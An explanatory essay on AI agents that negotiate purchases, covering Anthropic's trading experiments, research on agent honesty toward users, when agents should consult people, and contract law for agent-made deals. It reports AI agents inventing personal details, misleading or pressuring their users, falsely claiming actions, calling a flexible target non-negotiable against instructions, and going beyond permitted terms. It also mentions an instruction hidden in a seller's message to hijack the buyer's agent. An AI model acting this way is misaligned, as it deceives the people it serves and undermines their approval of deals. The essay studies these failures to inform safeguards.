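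After the live trading, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Results from Project Deal had suggested the same, but people there wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote aggressive ones might also have owned different things. Anthropic set the instructions itself in the reruns, which rules out that explanation. Repetition also averages out the luck of a single conversation. The reruns used the same people and books, however, so the result still describes only how Claude agents traded for one company's staff.

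### Learning what a person wants

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that an agent may not learn its principal's preferences because people can't state them completely and the agent can misread what they do state. Nobody could usefully rank a whole film catalogue, and few people selling a snowboard would think to list the equipment they plan to keep.

They expect the problem to depend on how many things a principal cares about. A house seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer also cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and perhaps a dozen other things. Small errors about each can add up. In the machine sale, the seller's agent needs to know little more than the two costs, $800 and $900. The factory might also care about spare parts, noise and whether the machine fits through the door, so its agent needs a longer interview.

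An agent could also read what its principal has already written. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 product descriptions and a user's past reviews, and had it predict what that user would choose, without training it for the task. They compared it with collaborative filtering, the standard method behind online recommendations, which learns from the recorded choices of many users. To match GPT-5, collaborative filtering needed between 300,000 and a million recorded interactions across all users on three Goodreads book datasets, and between 800,000 and 10 million on three Amazon datasets.

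Cruz and colleagues think reviews are so informative because they give reasons. A complaint about a novel's slow opening applies to many other novels, while a click records only one choice. When the researchers used a language model to turn the reviews into lists of characteristics that each user liked or disliked, the lists predicted choices as well as the original text did. Combining text with recorded choices worked better than either alone.

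An agent would learn from the factory's order history which machines the factory had bought. It would learn why the factory might pay for speed from an old email complaining that a late delivery had stopped the production line. But an agent with access to the factory's email could reveal far more to a seller, so it makes sense for one program to read the email and pass only the resulting values to the one that negotiates.

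A less obvious risk of interviews is that the agent may supply the preferences it is supposed to collect. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical problem with an AI coding agent. Anthropic randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86 per cent of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong. But if an agent remarks during an interview that four-week delivery is standard, a purchasing manager may agree because the agent said so. A later check would miss this influence, because the agent's figures would match the manager's. To avoid this, the manager should write down some choices before talking to the agent.

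### Friendly colleagues and small sums

The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from an AI company who would keep working together afterwards. One told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Strangers have less reason to hold back, and the experiments can't show whether a weak agent would lose more when trading with strangers.

When Anthropic's staff could talk directly to the shop agent, they immediately tried to make it misbehave, according to Anthropic. In Project Deal, nobody could write to anyone else's agent once trading started, so nobody could talk an agent into giving its goods away, as journalists did with the newsroom shop's agent. That restriction was probably a large part of why trading stayed orderly. Real sellers will write to a buyer's agent, and Anthropic also expects companies to design their offers to catch agents' attention,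 which may not help the people those agents serve.

Even in this friendly setting, agents made things up. One participant's agent offered a free day with her dog, and the other agent said its replies were slow because it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person on the internet. The outing went ahead and no harm came of it. In the machine sale, a similar made-up detail about a machine's service history could cost the factory thousands of dollars.

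The sums were also small, and people may notice a weaker agent more readily when more money is at stake. A person who loses $2.50 on a $12 item has little reason to check the agent's work, while a company spending $1,050 might ask for a second quote.

Both models in Project Deal came from Anthropic, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Anthropic also sells the model that did better, so it has an interest in the finding that a stronger model is worth paying for. The result is still credible, because other researchers had already found large gaps between models in simulated bargaining. But the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere, because Project Deal compared only two models in one office.

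### Cheap deals and mediocre ones

Shahidi and colleagues make the economic case for agents that lose a little on each deal. They start from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the cost of using a market shapes how people organise business. Someone has to find out prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Companies do many things in-house because buying them outside takes too much of this work. If agents can do the work for almost nothing, more of it becomes worthwhile.

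On this view, people want an agent either because it may decide better than they would, or because it may save them a lot of effort while deciding about as well or even slightly worse. Haiku could be useful for the second reason. Suppose a person values their time at $20 an hour and would spend fifteen minutes haggling over a used book. That time is worth $5, so if an agent gets a price $2.50 worse, the person is still $2.50 ahead.

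Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make deals that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In Project Deal, for example, one participant told their agent that it could buy itself a present for less than $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Few people would advertise the balls, answer questions about them and arrange a sale for $3.

Project Deal is consistent with this argument but did not test it. Anthropic did not run a market in which the same people traded for themselves, so nobody knows how many of the 186 deals would have happened without agents, at what prices, or how long they would have taken. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. These answers are encouraging, but the participants had been spending $100 provided by Anthropic rather than their own money.

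The savings also depend on whether sellers admit agents. Battelle (2026) noted in *The AI Debate* that United Airlines joined Amazon in November 2026 in barring AI agents from buying on its site. The companies cite safety and privacy. Battelle thinks they really want to keep control of the customer and of information, and he doubts the bans will last. If he is right about the motive, sellers will be slowest to admit agents in the markets where agents could save buyers the most, because those sellers have the most to lose from well-informed buyers. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, also expect a platform's decision to admit or exclude rival agents to affect how the gains are shared.

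### When people can't tell that their agent is weaker

In an ordinary market, bad products lose sales because buyers notice them, switch and warn others. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about agents, from benchmarks and word of mouth, though they recognise that developers may tune their agents to the benchmarks. Project Deal casts doubt on the value of word of mouth. If people represented by Haiku rate their deals as fair as people represented by Opus do, they will recommend Haiku just as strongly.

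Most buyers would not learn much from experience either. Suppose the prices that a factory pays for similar machines vary with a standard deviation of $100, and a better agent saves $20 on each. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the saving, the factory would need to randomly assign about 400 purchases to each agent. A supermarket chain could do that, but a household could not, nor could a small factory that buys two machines a year.

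Tomašev and colleagues list worse inequality among the risks of agent markets, and hidden differences in agent quality could cause it. Project Deal can't show that they will, because Anthropic assigned the better model at random. Inequality would grow if richer people regularly bought stronger agents and traded with people who had weaker ones. Free access to a good agent would then matter more than advice on instructing a poor one, because in both experiments the model made more difference than the instructions.

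Both sides may also pay for better agents without either gaining. Suppose a stronger agent costs $5 more per negotiation and shifts the price of the machine by $20 in its owner's favour. If only the seller upgrades, the factory pays $1,070. The factory then upgrades too, to bring the price back to $1,050, and each side ends up $5 worse off than if neither had upgraded. The agents' supplier collects the extra $10. Savings in staff time, or good deals that weaker agents would have missed, would help offset the two sides' losses.

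Someone who sees many deals could supply the information that individual users lack. A marketplace's operator knows what similar goods sold for and could tell each user how their prices compared. A model provider could replay a finished negotiation with a stronger model, much as Anthropic did with whole markets, and report the difference. But the provider would have to simulate the other side, and it would profit if the result persuaded users to upgrade, so an outside tester should run the comparison or at least check it.

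The results should go to the principal and not to the counterpart, because a seller that knows it faces a weak agent can open at a higher price and concede less. The factory therefore has good reason to find out how its agent compares with others and to leave the model's name off the public card that sellers' agents read.

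## 2025 to 2026: when an agent should ask its user, and who answers for the deal

In Anthropic's Project Deal, nobody could stop an agent once trading had begun, and people represented by the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair as everyone else rated theirs. A bad deal on a bag of ping-pong balls costs only a few dollars, but a factory buying machines has more reason to involve a person. Its purchasing manager can approve every offer before the agent sends it, approve only the final deal, approve only deals that a program flags as unusual, or let the agent close deals alone and review them later.

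### When an interruption is worth its cost

A simple rule covers all four. The agent should ask when

chance of an error × loss from the error > cost of interrupting

Suppose one machine deal in twenty contains a mistake that wipes out the factory's $150 gain, and a question takes up $5 of the manager's time. The expected loss is 5 per cent of $150, or $7.50, so the question is worth asking. It would not be worth asking if the chance of a mistake were below about 3.3 per cent.

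The rule assumes that the manager will catch the mistake. A manager who catches only half of the mistakes saves the factory $3.75 per question, which is less than the question costs. If the manager takes a day to reply, the idle production line adds about $9.50 to the cost of asking, so the chance of an error has to be nearly 10 per cent to justify the question.

To compare the four arrangements, suppose that the agent makes five offers per sale, the manager catches every mistake immediately, and a program flags 10% of deals, which contain 80% of the mistakes.

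| Arrangement | Cost of the manager's time | Expected loss from mistakes | Total per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every offer | $25.00 | $0 | $25.00 |
| Approve the final deal | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Approve flagged deals only | $0.50 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Review every tenth deal afterwards | $0.50 | $7.50 | $8.00, less anything recovered |

Approving exceptions is cheapest here because mistakes are concentrated in the flagged deals. A flagged deal has a 40 per cent chance of containing a mistake, compared with about 1 per cent for an unflagged one. If the flags were no better than chance, they would catch only a tenth of the mistakes, and approving every final deal would be cheaper. Later review looks poor in the table, but it can reveal a fault that would otherwise recur in hundreds of sales. It works best alongside one of the other arrangements.

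The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) recommends a version of approval by exception. A company should define which transactions, amounts, sellers and dates the agent can handle alone, and add checkpoints for riskier transactions. The company should also specify how much discretion the agent has over conditions the user never mentioned. For the factory, these could include an offer of free installation or a two-year service contract.

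### When limited authority helps

Asking its user can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede, provided the other side knows it. One way to do this is to send an agent with instructions it cannot change.

Suppose the factory's agent can pay at most $1,050 for one-week delivery, the manager is unreachable until after the deadline, and the seller can verify both facts. The seller, whose cost is $900, can accept a gain of $150 or get nothing. If the manager can be reached by phone, the seller can demand $1,100 and suggest that the agent ask. The manager has good reason to agree, since the factory would still gain $100 at that price, and a seller who foresees this is more likely to hold out.

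The tactic fails if the seller's agent has an equally firm minimum of $1,100, because the two sides then lose the whole $300. It is also less useful when the factory doesn't know the seller's cost. If that cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from $800 to $1,200, the factory's best fixed ceiling is $1,000, and half of all sellers would have to refuse it. The factory would gain $200 from each of the others, or an average of $100 across all sellers. It would average the same gain by splitting the surplus equally in every worthwhile sale.

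Requiring the manager to approve the final deal also limits the agent's authority. The manager can then demand one more concession after the agents have agreed. A seller that expects this may first agree to $1,080 so that it can afford to drop to $1,050 later.

### How agents behave when a user is present

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with a reachable user did better on average, although Schelling's reasoning suggests they might do worse. The advantage did not come from any limit on the agents' authority.

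The experiment consisted of 11,200 negotiations across seven games, including the sale of a bicycle, a service contract and the division of camping supplies. It tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, with both agents in each negotiation running on the same model. In half the negotiations, each agent received its user's private information in its instructions and worked alone. In the other half, one agent had a user to talk to. This user gave guidance at the start, answered questions during the bargaining and had to consent to the final deal, but saw only what the agent reported. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, so no real people took part.

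Having a user increased an agent's payout by an average of 13.7 per cent, measured against the highest average payout in each game. The gain was 35.8 per cent in a sale where only the price was negotiated. Having a user had no clear effect in two games where players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. The machine sale has elements of both kinds of game, so a user might help the factory's agent push down the price without helping it discover that early delivery is worth more to the factory than it costs the seller.

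Agents with users made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 for agents without users, and conceded in smaller steps. The share that bluffed by presenting a flexible preference as a fixed condition rose from 2.9 to 17.4 per cent. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned against making it any firmer, but the agent told its counterpart that it was non-negotiable. This is Schelling's tactic without a real constraint behind it. Bluffing in this way had almost no relationship with payouts.

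Pan and colleagues varied the user's role to find out what caused the gain:

| User's role | Change in payout | Agents that misled or wrongly pressured their user | Agents that did so to the counterpart, or went beyond the permitted terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Gives guidance at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Always replies "I'll leave it to you" or similar | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
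| No user | – | – | 2.6% |

Guidance at the start produced about half the gain, and there was no gain when the user offered no guidance. In a further test with four of the models, agents that could close deals without their user's consent earned nearly as much as those that needed it, so the need for approval doesn't explain the higher payouts. This only partly tests Schelling's argument, because no agent could prove to its counterpart that its authority was limited.

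The size of the gain also depended on which model played the user. In a game about dividing $100, three agent models gained an average of 24.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra as the user and 10.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the benefit may come from the advice of a second capable model, and a busy purchasing manager might not give advice as good.

### Approvals based on false reports

The column on misleading users matters most for approvals, because a manager can judge a deal only from the agent's description of it. About 13 per cent of agents with a full-time user reported something inconsistent with the negotiation or left out an important alternative. Others falsely claimed to have done things or invented a deadline. One agent told its passive user that it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal and blamed "the system".

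The rates varied widely between models. Half of the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents misled or wrongly pressured their user at least once, compared with 1.6 per cent of the GPT-5.6 Terra agents. These figures are approximate because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the behaviour, and Pan and colleagues checked its labels against one researcher's reading of 20 negotiations.

Removing the consent step cut the rate from 13.4 to 4.3 per cent in the four-model test. Part of that fall is expected, because an agent that doesn't have to describe the final deal has fewer chances to describe it wrongly. Letting the user read the agents' conversation left the rate about the same, at 13.9 per cent.

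A better remedy is to keep the approval step but have ordinary code, rather than the agent, describe the deal. The code can fill the approval screen from the seller's signed offer, showing the price, delivery date, expected gain and any unfamiliar terms. The manager could then rely on the figures even if the agent's summary was wrong. The worst arrangement in the table is the one in which a passive user approves whatever arrives. The agent earned no more than it would have alone, and more than one user in twelve was given false information or put under unjustified pressure.

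### How far an agent's loyalty should go

The same experiment raises the question of what an agent owes the other side. One view is that it owes its principal complete loyalty, because the counterpart has its own representative and any concession made out of fairness gives away the principal's money. Another view is that honesty and fair dealing limit that loyalty, as they do for human representatives.

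Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a reasonable outcome, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of an October 2026 Financial Times report. 凤凰网 adds that the company is studying "negotiation norms" for models that bargain with one another, including how often they should consult their users and how wary they should be of other AI agents. Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources and Anthropic declined to comment, so none of this is settled company policy.

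Lawyers already have a rule about honesty in negotiation. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which many states have adopted in some form, forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. But the official comment allows some bluffing, because negotiators don't ordinarily treat a statement about what a client would accept as a statement of fact. A 2006 opinion from the association draws a line at false claims about authority. Applied to the factory's agent, the rule would work roughly like this:

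| What the agent does | Actual position | Under the lawyers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that the factory doesn't want to pay more than $1,000 | It would pay $1,200 | Ordinarily allowed |
| Writes that the manager has forbidden any price above $1,000 | The manager approved $1,200 | Forbidden |
| Writes that another seller has offered $980 | No such offer exists | Forbidden |
| Does not mention that the production line is idle | The line is idle | Ordinarily allowed |

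The agent that called a flexible target non-negotiable might have followed this rule, but it still wronged its user, who had warned it against doing this. A rule about honesty to counterparts therefore can't replace a clear record of what the user wants.

Agents currently seem to lose little by being honest. Pan and colleagues found essentially no relationship between an agent's misconduct and its payout. But most of that misconduct looks like confusion, and a model that lies well might profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its profit, and it became less honest as its deals improved. Developers may therefore need to enforce honesty more strictly as their agents improve.

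In Project Swap, the book exchange, Anthropic told half of the 201 employees' agents to be ruthless and the other half to help others get books they liked too. The ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Colliander. Upgrading from Haiku to Opus had about six times that effect. But some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their users ranked lower, and a user who had not agreed to this would have good reason to object.

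It therefore makes sense to require honesty of every agent but let the principal decide how much to concede to the other side. The factory might pay $1,080 instead of $1,050 to keep a reliable supplier, and the manager can write that into the signed instructions. The agent shouldn't offer the extra $30 on its own initiative.

Anthropic's researchers also drew on the rules for stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need similar certification, including a test of whether the agent has understood its client. An exam would be easier to apply to agents than the duty to seek the best price. A broker can compare a share price with public quotes, but the machine sale has no public price, and the same duty would lead the buyer's agent to push for $900 and the seller's agent to push for $1,200.

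### Who is bound by the agreement

Once the factory's agent has accepted a deal, the factory usually can't get out of it by arguing that no person read it. The main US source of law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that 49 states have adopted. Under Section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. UETA's definition of an electronic agent covers any program that acts without human review, so language models probably qualify, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. New York hasn't adopted UETA and relies on its own statute and the federal E-SIGN Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

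UETA does let an individual cancel a transaction made in error if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) recommends letting customers review a purchase before it becomes final. A customer who sees an error and does nothing has arguably accepted the deal. UETA's protection covers only individuals, so the factory couldn't use it. It also refers to errors that individuals make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it may not cover errors by their own agents.

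In *Agentic...Zombies?*, Hoffman summarises the legal scholar James Toomey's argument that courts should not enforce any agreements between language models. If one model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts, an observer would think they had made a contract. But Toomey argues that their words may mean nothing, because neither model intends to communicate anything. He also argues that the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respect for people's choices, depend on human minds.

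Hoffman finds this persuasive for two programs unconnected to anyone's affairs, but not for commerce. If the factory deploys an agent and a seller ships a machine, a person chose to use the agent and another company relied on it. Companies that could disown their agents' deals would also have an incentive to use agents recklessly. UETA's official comment avoids the question of machine minds by finding the intention in how people program and use the agent. That is the better answer for the machine sale, but Hoffman acknowledges a harder category, in which the principal authorised the agent but not the particular transaction.

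### The UN model law

The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is surprising.

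Article 8 makes an exception. The other side can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Both conditions must hold. In the machine sale, they might apply as follows:

| What the factory's agent accepts for one-week delivery | Could the factory have expected it? | Should the seller have known it was unexpected? | Can the seller rely on it? |
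|---|---|---|---|
| $1,190 | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1,250, above its private limit | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| $10,500, after misplacing a decimal point | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| $1,250, after the seller hid an instruction in a message | Debatable | Yes | Uncertain |

The second row creates a problem for a buyer that keeps its limit secret. The seller doesn't know that $1,250 is too much, so the factory has to pay. If the factory had shown the seller a signed ceiling, it would have had a much better defence, but the seller would have known its limit. Showing a lower ceiling of $1,050 would hide the true limit of $1,200 and serve as the kind of commitment that Schelling described, but the factory would lose sellers who need more than $1,050.

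The outcome in the last row is uncertain because a court might decide that disguised instructions are a known risk and the factory should have expected one to succeed. The model law leaves other legal rules in place, so the factory might instead argue that the seller committed fraud.

Courts have already faced similar disputes. In Singapore, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine reversed trades that automated systems had made at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that Quoine had no right to reverse them. The court considered what the programmer of the software that had profited from the trades had known, because the software itself had no knowledge. In Canada, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a refund, and the airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic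 commerce* observes that both companies argued that the software was more than a tool, though for opposite purposes.

The European Law Institute (ELI) adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft contract terms for companies, but the institute had not approved them as of May 2026.

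### Who pays for a mistake

Under ordinary agency law, agents who cause a loss may have to cover it from their own assets, but the software can't pay. The law professor Deborah DeMott concludes that AI agents are not legal persons and have no legal capacity, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. The factory would therefore have to pay the seller first and then try to recover the money from another company.

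That could be difficult. Hoffman lists the possible defendants in a single failed purchase, including the buyer, the supplier, the purchasing platform, the model's developer and the payment company. Each can blame the others unless their contracts divide the risk. Providers often disclaim responsibility in their terms, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user. The Forum also recommends keeping logs of what an agent did and why. For a $150 loss on one machine, the factory would probably spend more on lawyers than it could recover.

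More money is at stake when an agent repeats a mistake. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* gives a hypothetical example from Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, the association's president. Over a weekend, a manufacturer's misconfigured purchasing agent accepts 12,000 contracts with a clause that makes the manufacturer cover claims against its suppliers, including claims the suppliers caused. On Monday, staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual.

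By doing so, the manufacturer may have ratified the contracts. Ratification means approving an unauthorised act afterwards, and a company can do it by knowingly accepting the benefits. The manufacturer could reply that nobody had read the clause, but Hoffman warns that a court may treat this as wilful blindness. A review could therefore come too late, even if it happened within days.

The approval rule should also count the expected loss across all the deals an error could affect. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a configuration error that would cost $150 on each of 12,000 deals. The expected loss is $18,000, so if asking the user costs $5, the agent should ask before the first deal under a new configuration, or when it first meets an unfamiliar clause. If it considered each deal separately, it would never ask, because the expected loss per deal is only $1.50.

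### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, developed a protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger to preserve a record of the legal terms. Launched on 24 June 2026, the Legal Context Protocol had Google, IBM and Wayfair among its founding contributors, according to Cejvan (2026), in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. A seller puts a small file at a standard web address so that any agent can find its terms. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, from a draft before the launch, describes four levels:

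1. The seller publishes its terms where an agent can find them.
2. The file includes a hash of the terms, which shows whether anyone later changed them.
3. The buyer's key signs the hash, which records explicit acceptance.
4. The file names a method and place for settling disputes, and ways to seek a remedy.

Suppose the seller's terms allow 30-day returns when the factory buys, but the seller later removes that promise. At the first level, the factory might have no proof of the earlier version. At the second, it could show that its saved copy matches the hash from the day of the sale. The third level would also prove that the factory's key was used to accept those terms, which could help the seller if the factory objected to another clause.

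The protocol can't show that the agent had authority to sign or that it understood the terms. McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, says the protocol doesn't address model errors or missing authority. According to the appendix, no binding legal authority settles whether an agent that uses a first-level service commits its principal to the published terms. UETA allows two programs to form a contract without human review, but that doesn't settle whether an agent accepted a document it never opened. In an example from the protocol's documentation, a person authorises a large commitment before the agent's key signs it. Legal Context Protocol presents this as evidence of consent.

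The association provides a forum for disputes, so it has an interest in agreements that name one. But the protocol doesn't require a dispute clause, and arbitration would make little sense for a $150 loss. For small, frequent sales, Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* suggests that a trusted program compare what was promised with what was delivered, before or around payment. The factory could also place $1,050 in escrow and release it when the machine arrives on time, which would prevent many disputes over late delivery.

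### Whether sellers can refuse buyers' agents

None of these rules requires a seller to negotiate with software. American law generally lets a private business choose its customers, subject to laws such as those on discrimination and competition. United Airlines and Amazon already bar outside agents from buying on their sites. FBT Gibbons' *What Epic Reveals About Agentic Commerce* argues that the terms of large platforms increasingly work like private regulation, because a small company may have no realistic choice but to accept them.

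Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells an automated negotiating service to car buyers, thinks sellers should have the right to check an agent's authority and protect customer data. But in an interview with Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, he argues that a dealer who would give a person a written price needs a compelling security or operational reason to withhold it from that person's authorised agent. CarEdge would benefit from such a norm, but the distinction between checking an agent and refusing to quote it a price is still useful. A seller can verify a signed mandate without learning the buyer's limit, whereas a blanket refusal mainly makes it harder to compare prices.

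Competition may discourage sellers from refusing to deal with agents. The three machine sellers have costs of $900, $960 and $1,020. If all of them deal with the factory's agent, the cheapest wins at just under $960 and gains about $60. If that seller refuses, the next one wins at just under $1,020. The factory pays about $60 more, and the seller that refused gives up its $60 gain. A seller with no close rivals faces no such penalty, so buyers are most likely to need a legal right to use an agent in markets where they have few alternatives.

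A seller could also admit agents and quote them higher prices. Shefska expects most agents to identify themselves openly, and points to a protocol that Meta and the software company Sierra are developing to help businesses recognise authorised agents. Identification would reduce fraud but also make it easier to treat agents' users differently. The factory could check whether its agent is being quoted higher prices by having an employee ask for the same quote without it.
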